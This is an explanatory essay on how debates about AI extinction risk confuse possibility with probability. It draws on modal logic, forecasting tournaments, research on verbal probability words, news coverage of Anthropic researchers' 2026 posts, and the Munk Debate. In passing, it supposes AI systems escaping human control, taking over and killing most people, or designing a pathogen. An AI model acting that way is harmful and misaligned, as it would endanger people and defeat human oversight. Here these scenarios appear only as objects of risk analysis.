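# Possibility and probability in disagreements about AI risk

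## What it means to call an AI catastrophe possible, probable or near

Researchers, company executives and politicians disagree about whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might kill humanity or permanently take away its control over its own future. They disagree partly about how probable such a disaster is, and partly because they use the same words to answer different questions. A possibility claim states that something could happen and leaves open how likely it is. A probability claim states how likely a defined event is to happen by a stated date.

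In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, made both a possibility claim and a probability claim in a single post on X. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes both. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" is a possibility claim, and it would hold even if the chance were one in a billion. Hubinger then gave a personal figure of ">10% within the next decade", which is a probability claim and far stronger. People in the field informally call someone's probability of an AI-caused catastrophe their p(doom). After the post, *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) described the term as "suddenly mainstream".

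Someone can reasonably argue that an AI catastrophe is possible without claiming that it is probable or near. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) describe ways AI might contribute to human extinction, but they don't estimate a probability and they warn that these possibilities "should not be confused with established forecasts".

### Three senses of "possible"

An event is possible relative to some set of limits, and the limits vary. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Modality* sorts kinds of possibility by these limits. An event is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction, physically possible if the laws of nature permit it, and epistemically possible for a person if nothing that person knows rules it out. Someone who has seen the forecast and says that it might rain tomorrow is describing an epistemic possibility.

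Suppose somebody points to a laptop and says, "The AI on this machine could switch off the national power grid tonight." The event is logically possible, because the sentence contains no contradiction. It is also physically possible, because no law of physics forbids software from sending commands to a power station. But it is epistemically impossible for the technician who removed the laptop's network hardware an hour ago and has the only key to the room, because what they know rules it out. At the same time, it is epistemically possible for a visitor who knows nothing about the hardware.

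"Cannot" is just as ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) collects ten true sentences containing the word, each true for a different reason. For example, nothing can travel faster than light because of a law of nature, while nobody can get from London to New York in under an hour because nobody has built a plane that fast. Much of the argument about AI concerns technological limits like the one on the flight. A sceptic who says that AI cannot kill everyone may mean only that no existing system has the necessary abilities or access. An opponent who replies that physics allows it would not then be contradicting the sceptic.

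Something can also be epistemically possible even if nature doesn't allow it. The encyclopedia's example is gold, which has atomic number 79. Many philosophers hold that nothing with another atomic number could be gold, but before chemists determined the number, no one had the evidence to rule out 78. Similarly, a person may be right to say "for all I know, an AI could do that" about a feat that turns out to be physically impossible. The remark is about what the speaker knows, and it can become false when the speaker learns more.

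### Credence, and what a possibility implies about it

A credence is a person's degree of confidence in a proposition, written as a number from 0 to 1 or as a percentage. Possibility, by contrast, has no degrees. A person who gives a catastrophe a credence above 0 treats it as possible, but calling it possible doesn't imply any particular credence.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability and Induction* gives the three standard rules for a probability function p. No event has a probability below 0. The event that covers every possible outcome, written Γ, has probability 1. And if two events cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities. Now take the empty event ∅, which no outcome makes true. It shares no outcome with Γ, and joining it to Γ leaves Γ unchanged, so

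p(Γ) = p(Γ) + p(∅), and therefore p(∅) = 0.

If an event has a probability above zero, at least one outcome makes it true, so the event is possible. But a possible event need not have a probability above zero, because the rules of probability require only that its probability be at least 0. They allow one in a trillion as well as one in two.

As the philosopher Hugh Mellor (2000) argues, a racehorse with a non-zero chance of winning the Derby can win it. He is writing about chances that exist in the world, such as an atom's chance of decaying, whereas a credence is a person's degree of belief. Someone who gives an AI catastrophe a credence of 10% is committed only to its being epistemically possible for them. Their figure is not evidence that physics allows the scenario unless there is some reason to trust their judgement.

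Some philosophers think that any event a person cannot rule out should get a probability above zero, a principle they call regularity. Easwaran (2014) challenges this principle with propositions that a person cannot rule out but for which any positive real number is too high. For example, if a fair coin is tossed forever, the probability of heads on every one of the first n tosses is 1/2ⁿ. This drops below any positive number as n grows, so any positive probability for "heads every time" is too high. An AI catastrophe need not be like this. But even if regularity is correct, it requires only a probability above zero and does not determine how far above.

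"It could happen" and "it is very unlikely" are compatible, and one person can sincerely assert both. Everyday listeners may take "could" to suggest that the event is fairly likely, but that suggestion comes from how people use the word in conversation rather than from its logical meaning.

### The four parts of a forecast

A forecast that someone else can check or dispute has four parts: an event, a horizon (the period within which the event must occur to count), the conditions the forecaster assumes, and a credence. Most public statements about AI risk leave out at least one of these.

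The terms for the catastrophe itself are the loosest. Sienicki and Sienicki separate human extinction from the irreversible collapse of civilisation and from permanent disempowerment, in which people live on, perhaps in comfort, but never regain any real influence over civilisation's direction. The usual umbrella term is existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, however, uses the related abbreviation "x-risk" only for extinction by AI, and says so in his blog post *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026). "Doom" is vaguer still. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), its meaning varies from speaker to speaker but generally includes extinction, disempowerment and collapse. The cause can also be unclear, since many people include nuclear war and climate change in their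 p(doom), or probability of doom, as King (2024) observes in *Stop talking about p(doom)*.

King also shows how horizon and conditions slip. "P(doom)" can stand for the probability that AI kills us within five to ten years, or within 80 to 200. It can also stand for the probability that we die shortly after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that can do whatever people can do), *given* that it arrives. This last is a conditional probability, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* defines as a ratio:

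P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided that P(B) is above zero.

Someone who thinks AGI has a 4% chance of arriving this century, and that extinction has a 50% chance if it does, should give the two together a probability of only 2%. The title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Gowers discusses, is also a conditional claim, and it doesn't specify how likely anyone is to build it. A probability can also be conditional on what people do about the danger, and in a thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, Yudkowsky argues that this is the useful kind of figure.

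A 2022 forecasting tournament gives a measure of how much these parts affect the number. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction, asked 169 people to estimate the probabilities of various disasters. About half were specialists. The others were superforecasters, generalists whom the organisers describe in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* as having "a track record of predictive accuracy over short time horizons". Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports the median answers on AI. "Catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" included any fall of the population below 5,000.

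| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The answers are four years old and may not reflect what the same people think now, but the pattern does not depend on their current views. Within the superforecasters' rows, the largest figure is more than 20,000 times the smallest, though the same group gave both. Part of the pattern follows from logic, because extinction by 2030 would also be extinction by 2100, so the probability for 2100 cannot be lower than the probability for 2030.

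The forecasts also depended on what participants were told to assume. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers told them to assume that AGI had arisen by 2070. Among the superforecasters who replied, the median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from an earlier 0.225% to 1%. Among the experts, it rose from 2% to 6%. The two questions defined extinction slightly differently, so the exact ratios deserve little weight.

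With the four parts in hand, the sentence "AI could wipe us out" turns into quite different claims depending on how one completes it:

- At some time, with no date and no assumptions, AI causes the death of every human being. Credence: above zero.
- By the end of 2100, with no assumption about what governments or companies do, AI reduces the population below 5,000. Credence: 0.38%.
- Somebody builds an AI far more capable than any human by 2090, using today's safety methods; given that, AI reduces the population below 5,000 by the end of 2100. Credence: 60%.

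The first version is only a claim of possibility, the second is the superforecasters' median, and the third is an invented example. One person could hold all three, even though the third sounds like it comes from a different camp. If that person thinks there is only a 0.5% chance that anybody builds such a system in that way, the risk from that route is 0.6 × 0.005, or 0.3%, which fits within the overall 0.38%.

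Hubinger's post meets this standard better than most. It names an event and a time horizon and gives a lower bound for the credence, but it doesn't state the conditions. Within days, Shendruk quoted "the next decade" correctly but then described the claim as a greater than 10% chance of destruction "by 2030". A decade from September 2026 ends in 2036, so the paraphrase shortened the horizon by six years and made the forecast considerably more alarming.

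### Why "likely soon" is two claims

"AI will probably destroy us soon" joins a claim about likelihood to a claim about timing. They come apart if one writes the probability of a catastrophe by some date T as a product:

P(by T) = P(ever) × P(by T | it happens at all).

Suppose an engineer expects people to keep AI under control, but thinks that if control fails, it will fail with the earliest very powerful systems. The engineer puts the chance of catastrophe ever happening at 2%, with 90% of that probability falling before 2040. A historian thinks no civilisation could manage such a technology for centuries, and puts the chance at 60%, with only 3% of that probability falling before 2040. Both would therefore give a 1.8% chance of catastrophe before 2040. They would seem to agree if asked only about that date, even though only the historian thinks catastrophe is likely and only the engineer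 thinks it would come soon if it came at all.

A longer time horizon alone can also make an unlikely event likely. With a constant risk of 1% a year, the chance that the event has happened after n years is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. This is about 10% over a decade, about 52% between now and the end of 2100, and almost 100% over a thousand years. There is no reason to expect risk from AI to stay constant, and people who disagree about the total risk often also disagree about how it will change over time.

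### The main positions

For any one event, five positions cover most of what people say.

Strictly speaking, to call an AI catastrophe impossible is to give it a probability of zero, and anyone who does so needs to explain which limit rules it out. This is the only position that can be refuted by showing that a catastrophe is possible. A single scenario consistent with the laws of nature and everything else we know is enough, but it doesn't show how likely a catastrophe is.

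Someone who calls an AI catastrophe *possible but negligible* accepts that it could happen but thinks the probability is too low to deserve attention. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2030, one in a million, seems to fit this description. But calling a probability negligible also involves a judgement about what deserves attention, so two people who give the same number may disagree about whether it is negligible.

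A catastrophe is *unlikely but serious* for someone whose credence in it is below one half but high enough, given the stakes, to matter. More of the dispute falls into this category than the tone of public argument suggests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a joint study by 11 sceptics and 11 people worried about AI. By the end of the study, the median sceptic gave an existential catastrophe by 2100 a probability of 0.12%, and the median worried participant 20%. Both medians imply that the catastrophe will probably not happen this century, but many of the sceptics still regarded their own forecasts as worryingly high. Hubinger's "more than 10%" also belongs here if read at its lower bound, although its horizon is short.

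The historian thinks catastrophe is likely but distant. A reader of *Stop talking about p(doom)* on the Effective Altruism Forum describes a version of this position: somebody who thinks that today's language models will never become AGI, but that real AGI will be hard to control, may give a high probability of doom before 2100 and a low one before 2030. The sceptics in the joint study leaned towards this position. Over the next thousand years, and for a broader set of outcomes that included a major fall in population or very low human well-being, their median was 30%, which is not "likely" in the ordinary sense but is close to the worried group's 40%. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median sceptic said 2450 and the median worried participant said 2045. Displacement need not be a catastrophe, but much of the groups' apparent disagreement about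 whether AI would do great harm was about when it would happen.

Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is likely and near gives it a probability above one half within years or a couple of decades, and so has to defend claims about both its likelihood and its timing. Gowers remarks that a 30% chance of AI killing everyone within five years is not an extreme view in some circles. That figure is below one half, but if the risk continued at the same rate for another five years, the total would be 1 − 0.7², or 51%. A person who had called extinction unlikely over five years would then have to call it likely over ten.

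## How people understand "could", "may" and "possible"

A speaker who says AI could cause a catastrophe may have a rough probability in mind, but the sentence doesn't contain it, so listeners have to guess. Their guesses can be far off, even when both speaker and listener are professionals.

In March 1951, US intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate that called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent sat on the board that had agreed the wording, and a few days later the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent (1964), in *Words of Estimative Probability*, recalls answering 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the questioner, whose staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members what they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. The vague wording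 had kept them from noticing that they disagreed about the odds.

Kent partly blamed the two meanings of "possible". In the broad sense, it covers everything that is neither certain nor impossible, so any of ten horses in a race could possibly win, "even the one with three legs". In conversation, people also use it for fairly low odds, somewhere below 40%, 30% or 20%. Calling something a "serious possibility" raises the odds by an unspecified amount. Kent wanted analysts to reserve "possible", without modifiers, for matters whose odds they could not estimate. Otherwise, they would choose from five grades of likelihood tied to numbers, with "probable" meaning about 75%. Colleagues he called the "poets" resisted, and the scheme did not prevail.

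He listed "could", "may" and "might" as synonyms of "possible", but noted that "could" can also describe capability. "The Soviets could develop this radar" may mean only that they are able to develop it, with no evidence that they are doing so. "AI could design a pathogen" is ambiguous in the same way, since it may describe what a system is able to do or suggest that there is some real chance it will happen.

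A companion survey, Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, asked 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers to put percentages on expressions such as "probably" and "may". Wark counted a meaning as agreed if at least 70% of the answers fell within ten percentage points of the most common one. "Probably" easily met that standard, with 90% of analysts close to 75%. "May" just met it, but "might" (66%), "could" (60%), "possibly" (53%) and "serious possibility" (49%) did not. The most common answer for "may", "might", "could" and "possibly" was 50%, but when respondents marked a range, Wark recorded its midpoint, so anyone who took "possibly" to mean anything from 10% to 90% was counted as answering 50%.

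### What "might" says by itself

Philosophers of language disagree about what "might" means, but it doesn't express a numerical probability on either of the two views below. The older view, which Keith DeRose and others have defended, is that "it might be raining" describes the knowledge of the speaker or the speaker's group by stating that rain is epistemically possible for them.

Seth Yalcin challenged that account in *Epistemic Modals* (2007) by comparing two suppositions. "Suppose it is raining and I don't know that it is raining" makes sense, but "Suppose it is raining and it might not be raining" does not. If "it might not be raining" meant only that the speaker doesn't know it is raining, the two sentences should be equally acceptable. Yalcin concludes that a person who says "might" is expressing a state of mind that leaves the matter open, rather than describing anyone's knowledge.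 Defenders of the older view can reply that, within a supposition, the relevant knowledge changes to include the rain.

The choice between these views affects what counts as a disagreement. Suppose one person says that AI might escape human control, and a better-informed engineer replies that it can't. If "might" describes the speaker's own knowledge, both can be right, because they have different evidence. On Yalcin's view, they disagree about whether to leave open the possibility that AI will escape.

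### How speakers choose the extreme

People who explain a risk often leave out its probability. Teigen (2025), in *EADM Lifetime Contribution Award, SPUDM 2025*, describes an earlier study in which people explained why activities such as mountain climbing are risky. They always mentioned how bad the outcome would be, but mentioned probability or frequency in fewer than 15% of cases. They favoured the word "can", as in "you can fall and be killed".

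People also tend to use "can" for the largest outcome available. In *Can > Will*, Teigen and Filkuková (2013) told people how a product varied and asked them to write natural sentences about it. For laptop batteries that lasted between 1.5 and 3.5 hours, people typically wrote that a battery *will* last 1.5 or 2.5 hours but *can* last 3.5.

Juanchich, Teigen and Gourdon (2013), in *Top scores are possible, bottom scores are certain*, found the same pattern for "possible". They showed 50 online participants bar charts of battery life, weight lost on a diet and the shrinkage of jeans. Between 73% and 77% completed "it is possible that..." with the highest value on the chart, although values at both ends were rare. Most also chose to add "up to". The pattern did not appear in a later experiment that used numerical probabilities instead of words.

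Teigen described to a class a lottery with 1,000 tickets, ten prizes of $100 and one of $1,000. When asked to complete "In this lottery, it is possible to win...", 80% of the students wrote $1,000. They also wrote $1,000 when asked to complete "it is almost impossible to win...". Two people in an argument could each use one of these sentences and seem to disagree, even though both think the chance of winning $1,000 is one in a thousand.

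The harm that AI might do also ranges from a single death to the death of everyone. If people talk about it as they talk about batteries, they will tend to use "could" for the most severe outcome, as Evan Hubinger did in "AI could kill all humans", which the press quoted in September 2026. The experiments did not involve AI, so this is an extrapolation, but the effect also appears outside consumer goods. *It can become 5 °C warmer* (Teigen, Filkukova and Hohle, 2018) reports five experiments on climate forecasts, in Norwegian and English, in which participants used "can", "could", "may" and "possible" for the highest projected values, whatever their probability.

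Later work limits the finding. In Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen's *People prefer to predict middle, most likely quantitative outcomes (not extreme ones)* (2023), 114 British residents chose both the probability word and the outcome. Only about 15% of the resulting statements named an extreme value, because most people preferred to say what was likely or expected. People therefore favour extremes with particular words, including "possible", rather than whenever they make predictions.

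### What listeners hear

People who hear that an outcome is "possible" usually don't see the data behind the claim, and they may take the word to mean a probability of about 50%. In a test that Juanchich, Teigen and Gourdon ran before their 2013 experiments, 43 Norwegian students read that it was "possible" that a laptop battery would last three hours. On average, they thought the speaker had a probability of 53% in mind. People can make the same inference about an extreme value they chose themselves. Juanchich and colleagues describe an earlier study in which participants looked at projections of sea-level rise and picked 45 cm as a "possible" amount. That amount occurred in 10% of the projections, but the same participants then estimated its probability at 50%.

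There are two reasons to discount this apparent fivefold exaggeration somewhat. People often say "fifty-fifty" when they mean that they have no idea, as Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued in 1999. And if people read "45 cm" as "45 cm or more", the true probability is higher than the frequency of that one value. The 2023 experiments tested the second explanation with predictions about batteries and jeans. Only about 20% of participants read the predictions as upper or lower limits, and those who did gave no higher probabilities than the rest. Participants also overestimated the chances of middling outcomes, so the error isn't limited to extreme ones.

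People may take "can" to imply a higher frequency when the outcome is bad. In *Interpretations of "can" and "will" in Consumer Communication About Risks and Benefits*, Filkukova and Teigen asked people how often various effects of drugs and cosmetics occurred. Participants judged that side effects that "can" happen were more frequent than the products' intended benefits.

A probability word suggests how likely an event is, but it also draws attention either to the event happening or to it not happening. Teigen told people about two forecasters, one who said it was "possible" that the oil price would reach $20 and one who said it was "not quite certain". Two thirds thought the second forecaster had the higher probability in mind. But when a different group learned that the price had reached $20, two thirds said the first forecaster had been more right. "Possible" draws attention to the event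 happening, so a forecaster who uses it gets credit if the event happens, even though people take the word to mean a lower probability than "not quite certain".

*Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) is the largest recent test of this effect, with eight experiments and 4,150 participants. In one experiment, 481 UK residents read a forecast that called an event either "unlikely" or "a small possibility". They gave the two phrases similar average probabilities, 24% for "unlikely" and 19% for "a small possibility". But when they had to pick a reason to complete the forecast, 97% of those who read "unlikely" chose a reason why the event would not happen, compared with 20% of those who read "a small possibility". Participants were also more than twice as likely to think a scientist was disagreeing with colleagues when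 the scientist said "unlikely".

A sceptic who calls an AI catastrophe "unlikely" and a worried researcher who says there is "a small possibility" of one may assign it the same probability. Their audience will probably hear the first phrase as a reassurance and the second as a warning, and may assume that the speakers disagree about the evidence.

### When small chances weigh too much

Even if the number reaches the listener intact, it can have more influence than its size warrants. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, had 25 graduate students choose between gambles and sure amounts of money, and worked out from the choices how heavily each probability had counted. For losses, they fitted the function

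w(p) = p^δ / (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ), with δ = 0.69,

where p is the stated probability and w(p) is its weight in the decision. For a 1% chance, the top of the fraction is 0.0417 and the bottom is 1.051, so the weight is 0.040. People thus treated a 1% chance of a loss roughly as someone who took probabilities at face value would treat a 4% chance. A 5% chance had a weight of about 11%. A 50% chance had a weight of only 45%, so the excess is confined to the lower part of the scale.

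This function describes choices rather than beliefs, so someone can understand that a risk is 1% and still pay to avoid it as though it were 4%. The gambles also did not include probabilities below 1%, so the function is poor evidence about how people treat a one-in-a-million chance of extinction.

When an outcome is frightening enough, people may almost stop responding to its probability. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this "probability neglect" in a 2002 article. In an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee (2001), the median participant would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20, and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. For a painful but harmless electric shock, the amounts were $7 and $10, so making the shock 99 times as likely raised the median payment by less than half. The payments were hypothetical, and an electric shock is much less serious than human extinction,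 but an audience that responds in this way would react to "AI could kill everyone" much as it would to "AI will probably kill everyone".

Adding detail to a scenario can raise people's estimates of its probability. At a conference in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Their average estimate was 0.14%. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* that relations would be suspended, and gave an average of 0.47%. The second scenario cannot be more probable than the first, because relations are suspended in both. But the invasion supplied a cause, which made the suspension easier to imagine. The wording of the steps also matters. According to Teigen, people may judge two "likely" events together to be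 more likely than one of them, while two "uncertain" events together seem more uncertain than one.

A step-by-step account of how AI might kill everyone carries the same hazard, since each added step makes the story more vivid and less probable. But a listener may be right to worry more after hearing one. If it describes a route to disaster they had never considered, they have a reason to think disaster as a whole is more likely. It would be a mistake, though, to consider that particular story more probable than disaster as a whole.

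But people also seem to give a rare loss too little weight when they have to discover it for themselves. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Ralph Hertwig and colleagues (2004) offered people a choice between a sure loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. Of those who read the odds, 64% took the sure loss, compared with 28% of those who learned the odds only by pressing buttons and seeing what came up. Part of the reason is that a person who tries the risky button seven times has a 48% chance (0.9⁷) of never seeing the loss.

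No one can learn the frequency of human extinction from experience. But people who have used AI every day for years without seeing a catastrophe may therefore give the risk too little weight, while people who know the danger mainly from written scenarios may give it too much. So psychology alone can't show whether the public overestimates or underestimates the risk from AI.

### What adding a number repairs

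The obvious remedy for vague words is to put numbers beside them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, officially defines "very likely" as more than 90% and "very unlikely" as less than 10%. In a study reported in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009), 223 volunteers at an American university read sentences from the panel's 2007 report, some of which the researchers had altered, and estimated the probabilities the sentences were meant to convey. A quarter took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Among readers who saw no numbers in the sentences, the median reading of "very unlikely" was 33%. When a numerical range stood next to each term, that median fell to 17%, and the share of estimates outside the official ranges fell from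 53% to 41%.

Even with the numbers in front of them, most readers gave "very unlikely" a probability above the official limit. The wording of some sentences may have contributed, since one was about how unlikely it was that heat waves would *not* become more frequent. But the general pattern held when Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, repeated the exercise with 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. Readers again interpreted the terms as closer to 50% than the official definitions, and adding numerical ranges again helped.

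The number has to be in the sentence itself. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, gave 924 people statements from US intelligence reports in one of four formats, and measured how far each reader's range overlapped with the official one:

| What readers had | Average overlap with the official range |
|---|---|
| Words alone | 32% |
| A link to a table of meanings | 39% |
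| A box that appeared when the cursor was over the word | 40% |
| Numbers in brackets after the word | 66% |

About half of the people who had the link or the box never used it, so a careful definition of "unlikely" in an appendix will not help most readers much.

Adding a number in brackets doesn't solve every problem, because the event itself may still be vague. Budescu, Broomell and Por used a sentence about a "large abrupt transition" in ocean circulation, and they point out that readers may disagree about what counts as large and abrupt as well as about the odds. Readers of "a 5% chance of AI doom" may likewise disagree about what counts as doom. *‘Unlikely’ Outcomes Might Never Occur, But What About ‘Unlikely (20% Chance)’ Outcomes?* reports that people still tended to choose extreme outcomes, at the high end of a range, when the phrase combined the word with the number. Stating the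 figure clearly also doesn't eliminate the overweighting that Tversky and Kahneman measured, since their participants were already given the probabilities as numbers.

Numbers can steer attention too. In one of the 2025 experiments by Juanchich and colleagues, both "a 10–33% probability" and "a small probability" that warming would reach 3 °C drew attention to the chance that it would happen, whereas "unlikely" drew attention to the chance that it would not. Replacing a word with a number can also lose something the speaker wanted to convey. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that words communicate an implied recommendation more clearly than they communicate a probability, and that numbers do the reverse. A reader told "2%" may understand the forecast better but still not know whether the speaker thinks anyone should act on it.

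All of these experiments on brackets used words such as "likely" and "unlikely", for which an institution had already fixed a range. "Could" has no such range, so a speaker who adds a number to it has to estimate that number. Kent wanted to keep "possible" for cases where the evidence does not support an estimate. Adding a percentage in those cases would make the sentence more precise without adding to what the speaker knows.

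## How participants in public debates about AI risk talk past each other

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and explained why on X. He had worked for three years at Anthropic and OpenAI on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the ...". Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that "AI could kill all humans", and estimated the probability at more than 10% within the next decade. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, added that extinction or something similarly bad "could happen in the next few years".

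Coxon, Marks and Hubinger made three different claims. Coxon and Marks gave rough dates but no probability. Hubinger endorsed Coxon's warning but left out the date when he said what was possible. His probability covered a longer period, ending in 2036, so he gave no odds for 2030. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) printed the three posts together, but its opening line summed them up as a warning that AI "could destroy humans this decade".

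### How two sentences became one

Many news outlets joined Hubinger's two sentences into a single claim that there is a more than 10% chance AI "could" kill all humans. CBS News did so in the headline *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* did the same but kept the ten-year horizon. PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026) put the whole joined sentence in quotation marks, as if Hubinger had written it. The BBC also joined the two sentences, in a version that Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026) quotes.

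Read literally, the joined sentence gives the probability of a possibility. That differs from the probability of the event. Anything that happens must have been possible, so for an event E,

P(E) = P(E is possible) × P(E | E is possible).

Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that somebody will build an AI within ten years that is capable of killing everyone, and a 5% chance that such an AI, once built, would do so in that time. The engineer so gives a 10% chance that AI *could* kill everyone and a 0.5% chance that it *will*. Hubinger's 10% was the chance that AI will kill everyone, which is twenty times the engineer's 0.5%, but the same headline could describe both views.

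The sentence makes no more sense if "could" means that a person can't rule something out. Hubinger had already said that AI could kill all humans, so his probability for "could" would then be close to 100%.

Many readers probably understood the headlines correctly anyway. In everyday English, "a 30% chance it could rain" means a 30% chance of rain, and the "could" adds nothing. But readers can't tell whether a writer is using "could" loosely or describing an AI's abilities. McGreevy (2026) avoided the problem by leaving the word out in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*.

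Some reports also changed the date. The headline of Chen's *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* (2026) combined Hubinger's number with Coxon's deadline and attributed the result to Coxon, who had given no number. The article itself reported Hubinger's ten years correctly. Shendruk made the same change of date six days later. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over the ten years, only about 4.4% would fall before the end of 2030, so moving the date more than doubles the risk for that period.

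The summary above Maxwell's *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (2026) replaced the ten-year timeframe in Hubinger's post with "in the future" and added the condition "without proper safeguards". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reported that researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of extinction within a decade, which reduces Hubinger's probability claim to a possibility claim.

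### What people objected to

Much of the criticism that followed was about whether Hubinger should have given a number at all. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argues that when the public hears "10%" from the head of alignment science at Anthropic, they assume it is an expert estimate based on evidence. But nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a record of predicting one. Shendruk makes a similar complaint, that such a number rests on the speaker's reputation rather than on data. (Whether any figure of this kind means something is a separate dispute.)

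Gold accepts that AI poses serious risks and wants researchers to warn people without using numbers. That would remove the borrowed authority of numbers, but it would leave the audience to interpret "could", and in experiments people have taken "possible" to mean a probability of around 50%. An audience that heard only Hubinger's first sentence might have inferred a higher probability than the one he gave.

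Others suspected marketing, since Anthropic was weeks from a stock market listing. In reply, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* pointed out that influential people in AI had said similar things for years. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, had put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly". Fortune (2023) had quoted Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, on a "10 to 20% chance" of an AI takeover in which many or most people die.

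These earlier statements are good evidence that Hubinger meant what he wrote, but much weaker evidence that 10% is right, because people who work together and read the same arguments can make the same mistake. The figures also describe different events. Things can go very badly without anyone dying, and a takeover can kill most people without causing extinction.

The size of the audience doesn't help settle the number either. Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days, while Jan Leike's similar resignation post from OpenAI in 2024 had 6.1 million. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, attributes part of the difference to growing public anger about data centres. He also cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an "availability cascade", in which a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it, whether or not it is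 true.

Axios describes another misunderstanding. People inside an AI company may use "10%" as shorthand for being very unsure about an unprecedented technology. People outside want to know whether the technology is safe, and they hear the figure as they would hear an aircraft manufacturer announce a one-in-ten chance that its next generation of planes will end in catastrophe. Their reaction is reasonable, since a 10% chance of death is alarming whatever the reason for the estimate.

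### The Munk Debate

In June 2023 the Munk Debates, a Canadian series, held a debate on the resolution "AI research and development poses an existential threat". The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argued for it. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Melanie Mitchell, who studies intelligence in people and machines, argued against. The audience votes before and after each debate, and the side that gains votes wins. About two thirds of the audience supported the resolution beforehand and a slightly smaller majority did afterwards, so LeCun and Mitchell won.

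The resolution contained no probability, date or conditions, so the votes don't measure how large the audience thought the risk was. Someone who put the chance of extinction this century at 2% could reasonably have voted either way, and someone whose estimate fell from 60% to 20% during the evening might have voted yes both times.

Steven Byrnes's *Munk AI debate* (2023) lists several ways the speakers talked past each other. Byrnes works on AI safety and agreed with Tegmark and Bengio, but he criticises both sides. He writes that LeCun denied there was an existential risk because people would solve the problem, whereas Tegmark and Bengio wanted people to acknowledge the risk so that they would solve it. Byrnes compares this to fire in a city. An outsider can observe that fires rarely spread, but the fire chief, whose work keeps them from spreading, has to treat the danger as extremely serious.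 LeCun was estimating the risk given the safety work he expected, while his opponents were describing the risk if nobody did that work, and those two estimates can differ greatly without contradicting each other.

The speakers also argued about dates, which the resolution didn't mention. According to Byrnes, Tegmark and Bengio thought superhuman AI might arrive in 5 to 20 years. LeCun gave a similar range for human-level AI but didn't expect it to come from language models. Mitchell thought dangerous AI would not arrive in the "foreseeable future" but didn't say how many years that was. Byrnes replies that if astronomers found a giant meteor due to hit the Earth in 2123, nobody would hesitate to call it an existential threat. He also complains that Bengio came close to conceding that the risk matters only if such AI is less than 20 years away.

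Byrnes says that all four debaters and the moderator also mixed up claims about the world with claims about policy, repeatedly moving from whether the threat exists to what governments should do about it. A person can think alcoholism is a big problem and still oppose Prohibition. Byrnes put the chance that AI causes human extinction within 50 years above 10%, but was weakly against a proposed ban on large training runs.

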